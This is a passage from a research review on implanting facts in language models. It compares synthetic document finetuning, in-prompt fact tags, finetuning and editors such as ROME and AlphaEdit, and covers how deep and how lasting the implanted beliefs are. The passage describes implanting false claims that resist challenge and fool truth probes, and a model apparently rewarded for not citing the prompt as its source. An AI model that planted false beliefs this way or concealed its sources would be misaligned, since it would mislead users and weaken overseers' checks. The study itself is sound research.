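Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. Their tests of generality included practical tasks, questions about consequences, and rough numerical estimates. A model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers.

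SDF and prompting both did well on all but the egregious claims. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three kinds of test. It often inserted one aspect of a claim without the rest.

I would not treat all of SDF's success here as inference, because the descriptions the documents were based on included consequences, so some documents may have stated the answers directly. The same problem arose when Lampinen and colleagues added a model's own conclusions to its training data. In one published answer, a model estimating tuition revenue brings up an invented theory about Fibonacci numbers in financial trading and gives a precise figure for how much it improves predictions. The model used its training text without being asked about it, but it may not have inferred anything.

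Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but reduced the number of different instructions for writing them, down to a single instruction to paraphrase the description. The variety of the documents made little difference on direct questions about the claim, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on indirect questions. The more varied documents could also have mentioned more of the claim's consequences, so the experiment does not show whether the models integrated the claim better or were trained on more of its consequences.

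#### Defending the claim

SDF and prompting gave different results when the experimenters challenged what the models had been taught. They told a model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in text that repeated the false claim, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. SDF models mostly kept to the claim, while prompted models often gave it up. For example, when told to rely on common sense and first principles, the SDF model still reported that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both correctly reported that voters had rejected it.

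Slocum and colleagues repeated six of the experiments with Qwen3-32B and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, but the added reasoning had almost no effect.

SDF was weakest on egregious claims. The model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A model can therefore pass one test of a new fact while retaining the old one, much as Holmov and colleagues found that old facts survive a ROME edit.

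SDF models often abandoned even plausible claims when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a detailed false account had a similar effect on the original model, so the result may mostly reflect how strongly any model relies on documents in its prompt.

#### Looking inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also trained a linear probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal vectors. Except on the egregious claims, the probe usually classified the implanted false version as true and the true version as false, in prompted models as well as SDF models. Since prompted models stopped asserting the claims so easily, passing this probe is weak evidence that a change is deep.

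They then ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 false and 20 true claims that they had implanted and 20 facts that they had not. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe caught most of the false claims that SDF had implanted, but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

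When the probe caught a false claim, it may have detected how the model learned the claim rather than whether the model treated it as false. Words for surprise were far more common in the generated documents than in ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have relied partly on features related to how normal or unusual something is.

#### Was it a fair contest?

AlphaEdit received short statements, while SDF received 20 million tokens of connected prose. Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit many different rewrites of each statement, but its results did not consistently improve, so quantity alone can't explain the gap between the methods. The format may explain more of it. If a statement was too short, the model could not connect it with the rest of the story. If it was too long, the vectors that AlphaEdit takes from the subject and object also represented the surrounding words, so the edit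 attached the change to those words too.

The comparison therefore shows that SDF is much better at teaching a long story. It gives little indication of how the two would compare on a fact such as "Tomasz Velderin lives in Hanoi", which fits AlphaEdit's format exactly. AlphaEdit also chooses a layer by tracing where the model holds the existing fact, and there is no existing fact to trace for an event after the cutoff.

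Only the five after-cutoff claims are relevant to a comparison on facts that contradict nothing, and they are a poor sample. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events and mostly implanted versions in which the events had not happened. These versions were already plausible to the original model, so its answers agreed with many of them before SDF. On open-ended questions, the original model declined to answer half the time, compared with 20% for the SDF models, and the scores cover only the answers it gave. The scores after SDF therefore overstate what the model learned, the same problem that Huang and colleagues found in older editing datasets.

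Across all 24 claims, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted SDF's success well, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. This supports the view that contradiction makes a fact harder to teach, and suggests that the difficulty increases gradually with the strength of the old answer, so "contradicting" covers a wide range of cases.

#### Repetition and side effects

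Claims usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Training many times on a small set of documents worked about as well as training once on a large set for the more plausible claims, but not for the egregious ones. On a false claim about programming practice, the score fell from 80% to 50% when the experimenters used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 for the same number of training steps.

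SDF also made models bring up the claim where it didn't belong. For example, a model with a false belief about the ALS drug Relyvrio could mention the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding web text reduced this, as did starting each generated document with a fixed marker that was left out of the loss. The model then learned to associate talking about the claim with the marker. Even with both measures, the models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

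### One model for any claim in a tag

SDF needs a new training run for every claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to train only once. The experimenters generated about 10,000 false facts and 200 to 500 documents for each. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on the documents, each preceded by a prompt with the relevant fact in a special tag, and calculated the loss only on the document. After training, a user puts a new fact in the tag. As with a hypernetwork, one training run covers all later facts, but here the fact stays in the prompt and the weights don't change again.

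An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source in either its answer or its reasoning. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. The success rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model often acted on the facts too, but it nearly always mentioned that they came from the prompt.

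The experimenters compared this model with 25 SDF models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. It came close to them on consequences and numerical estimates, except for facts from after the cutoff. It did worse on practical tasks, on questions that presupposed the truth, and when a user pushed back. Further training, which rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt, closed some of these gaps. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of success, so the model may have improved partly by learning not to mention its source.

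Facts about events after the model's training cutoff were among the hardest for this method, though they are the easiest for SDF. The experimenters attribute this to the model having no information about these events, which leads it to treat the fact as coming from the prompt. An invented resident would presumably cause the same problem. The method is therefore better suited to testing how a model behaves under many false assumptions than to studying how it learns a new fact.

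The model with the tag did have one advantage. It kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or places invented for the test, while the SDF models lost much of theirs.

### Why finetuning looked like a poor editor

Papers on model editing usually treat finetuning as a weak baseline that their new method beats. Much of this reputation comes from how researchers ran finetuning.

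Gangadhar and Stratos made two changes. They computed the loss only on the new object, not on the words before it. They also added rough paraphrases to the training data to help with new wordings, and unrelated facts to protect other knowledge. The table shows results for 10,000 edits made together to GPT-J. The score is the harmonic mean of success on the trained prompt, success on rewordings, and locality, so it is low if any of the three is low.

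| Method | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 26.4 |
| MEND | 23.1 | 20.0 |
| ROME | 50.3 | 2.6 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 50.8 |
| Plain finetuning | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| Finetuning with both changes | 86.5 | 62.0 |

ROME and MEND were not designed to change 10,000 facts at once. When Gangadhar and Stratos changed one CounterFact fact at a time in GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 89.2 and their method scored 83.1. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the text. After the 10,000 changes, GPT-J's text became far more repetitive. Adding a loss on ordinary Wikipedia text mostly fixed this and lowered the score only to 84.8.

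Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found another cause in the order of training. Ordinary finetuning goes through the whole dataset several times. The editing studies instead trained on one fact until the model had memorized it, then moved to the next and never came back. Yang and colleagues compared the two orders on 1,000 facts, changing nothing else. For Llama-3-8B and ZsRE, they report these percentages for FT-M, a common finetuning baseline, and AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA:

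| Measure | FT-M, one fact at a time | FT-M, repeated passes | AdaLoRA, one fact at a time | AdaLoRA, repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained questions | 75.3 | 99.7 | 3.8 | 90.5 |
| Reworded questions | 67.2 | 91.8 | 3.3 | 69.7 |
| General ability | 28.3 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 49.9 |

The old procedure made the model forget earlier facts as it learned later ones. By the end, the model trained with FT-M had kept 51% of the first 200 facts and 96% of the last 200. With repeated passes, it kept at least 97% of every group of 200.

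Another baseline, FT-L, scored near zero regardless of order because it trains only on the last token of the answer. Larger batches also preserved more of FT-M's general ability, but slightly reduced its performance on reworded prompts.

Yang and colleagues then finetuned one part of the network at a time, which gave 160 choices in Llama-3-8B. Nearly all of them produced almost perfect recall. Hase and colleagues also found that recall hardly depends on the layer, as did Feng and colleagues. Finetuning early layers worked best on rewordings, while finetuning later layers did the least damage to general ability. With well-chosen layers, Yang and colleagues report an editing success rate 33.72% above the best competing methods on average, and stable results for up to 100,000 edits.

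Part of the advantage comes from changing the task. Repeated passes require having all the facts at once, or retraining on the accumulated facts whenever a new one arrives, whereas a sequential editor adds each fact without revisiting earlier ones. Needing all the facts at once is no drawback for an experimenter with a fixed list of invented facts, and the old comparisons provide little evidence of how well finetuning would work for her. The two studies show that finetuning can match or beat editors on recall and locality, but neither tested two-hop questions, so it remains unclear which method makes the facts more usable to the model.

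### A world with nothing but invented facts

In a pretrained model, it is hard to measure everything an update has changed. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial facts. Each fact links a numbered subject to a numbered object through one of several relations, and subjects, relations and objects share no tokens. In the basic setup, a model with 31 million parameters learned six facts about each of 120,000 subjects with 95% accuracy. The researchers could then change a fact and check the effect on the others without relying on a benchmark.

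Every fact was invented, but the edits belong in the contradicting row of the grid because the model had first learned a different answer. The edits changed a single fact, ten facts that shared an answer, ten facts with different answers, or every fact of one relation. In another version of the data, one relation completely determined a second, so the researchers could test whether changing a fact in one also changed the corresponding fact in the other.

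Iofinova and Alistarh compared full finetuning, low-rank finetuning and ROME, and found notable differences. Changing only some layers often worked better than changing all of them, but the best layers depended on the method and on how much had to change. Limiting the rank of the update sometimes made it more effective. Activation patching was of limited use for choosing layers, as Hase and colleagues had found for causal tracing in larger models. It was hard to make the model forget a whole relation without seriously damaging the rest.

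The experimenters filled the models with almost as many facts as they could hold, so a new answer may have to displace something already stored. This need not be true of a large model. The design would be easy to adapt to the missing comparison, however. Some subjects would start without a value for one relation. Half of the new facts would supply those values and the other half would overwrite existing ones, with every update rule tested on both halves using the same tokens.

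### Whether the facts survive later training

A fact from pretraining usually survives when someone finetunes the model for another purpose. Wen and Zhang tested whether facts inserted after pretraining do too. They chose 50 CounterFact statements that GPT-2 XL reliably completed with the true answer, and inserted false answers using ROME, MEMIT, finetuning of a single layer, or the hypernetwork MALMEN. They then finetuned the model on web text, on other facts, on classifying film reviews, or on following instructions, after removing anything related to the edits from the training data.

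The models forgot the inserted facts more readily than 100 facts they had known since pretraining. Retention of these older facts fell from 100% to about 80% after editing and stayed there through the later training. MALMEN's edits lasted best, surviving about as well as the older facts except when the later training consisted of other facts. ROME had the highest retention when the new data were short factual statements like the ones it had edited, but ROME and MEMIT had the lowest in the other three kinds of training. Results for instruction training on Llama-3-8B were similar.

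Wen and Zhang infer that inserted facts differ inherently from facts learned in pretraining. Their comparison exaggerates the difference, because they chose pretraining facts that the model already gave with high confidence. The inserted facts were also false, so true answers that survived the edits may have returned. But gains from invented passages also faded in Chang and colleagues' experiments, so the return of true answers can't be the whole explanation. An experiment that teaches both invented facts and facts that contradict what the model knows, before the same later training, would show how much contradiction matters.

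Whether an edit survived later training also depended on which layers that training changed. In one test, ROME and finetuning edited layer 10 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, and later training changed only a window of five layers. The edits degraded most when the window was centred on layer 10. In another test, edits in layer 1 survived as well as the older facts did if later training did not change the first 40 layers. An experimenter can therefore protect a taught fact by choosing which layers to train afterwards, but only if she knows which layers hold it. That is easier to know after a ROME edit than after ordinary finetuning.

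### Choosing between the methods

Finetuning on a short statement may be as fast as a direct edit. Gangadhar and Stratos finetuned GPT-2 XL in about 1.4 seconds per fact, while ROME took about two seconds on different hardware. SDF is expensive mainly because of its documents, which cost Slocum and colleagues about $80 per claim with one model and $16 with another. The table therefore lists SDF separately from finetuning on short statements, although both use the same update rule.

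| | Finetuning on short statements | SDF | ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | Hypernetworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the location | The gradient, within the layers left open to training | The gradient, within the same limits | The experimenter, often with the help of tracing | The hypernetwork, within the layers it can change |
| Data for each fact | One sentence to a few dozen | Thousands of generated documents | One sentence with a marked subject and object | One statement or document, after thousands of practice examples |
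| Compute for each fact | Seconds to minutes for small models | A long training run, plus the cost of writing the documents | A few seconds, after collecting statistics on ordinary text | Usually seconds or less, after hours or days of training |
| Control over the change | The wording, the other training text and the open layers | The same, plus which consequences the documents state | The layer, the key and the target value | The practice questions and the penalty for side effects |
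| Typical side effects | Loss of other knowledge; answers that imitate the training text | Mentions of the claim in unrelated answers; a weaker sense of what is real | The new answer to other questions about the subject; collapse after many edits | Changes common to all facts; interference when combining updates |
| What a success shows | Training on this text produced a usable change | The same, unless the documents already gave the answer | The chosen layer can supply the fact | Some weight change supports the answer, though the hypernetwork may have supplied the conclusion |
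| What a failure may mean | A poor recipe, or a model that can recall the fact but not use it | Too few or too uniform documents, or a strong old answer | The wrong layer, a poor target value or an unsuitable format | Too little practice, or practice on the wrong questions |
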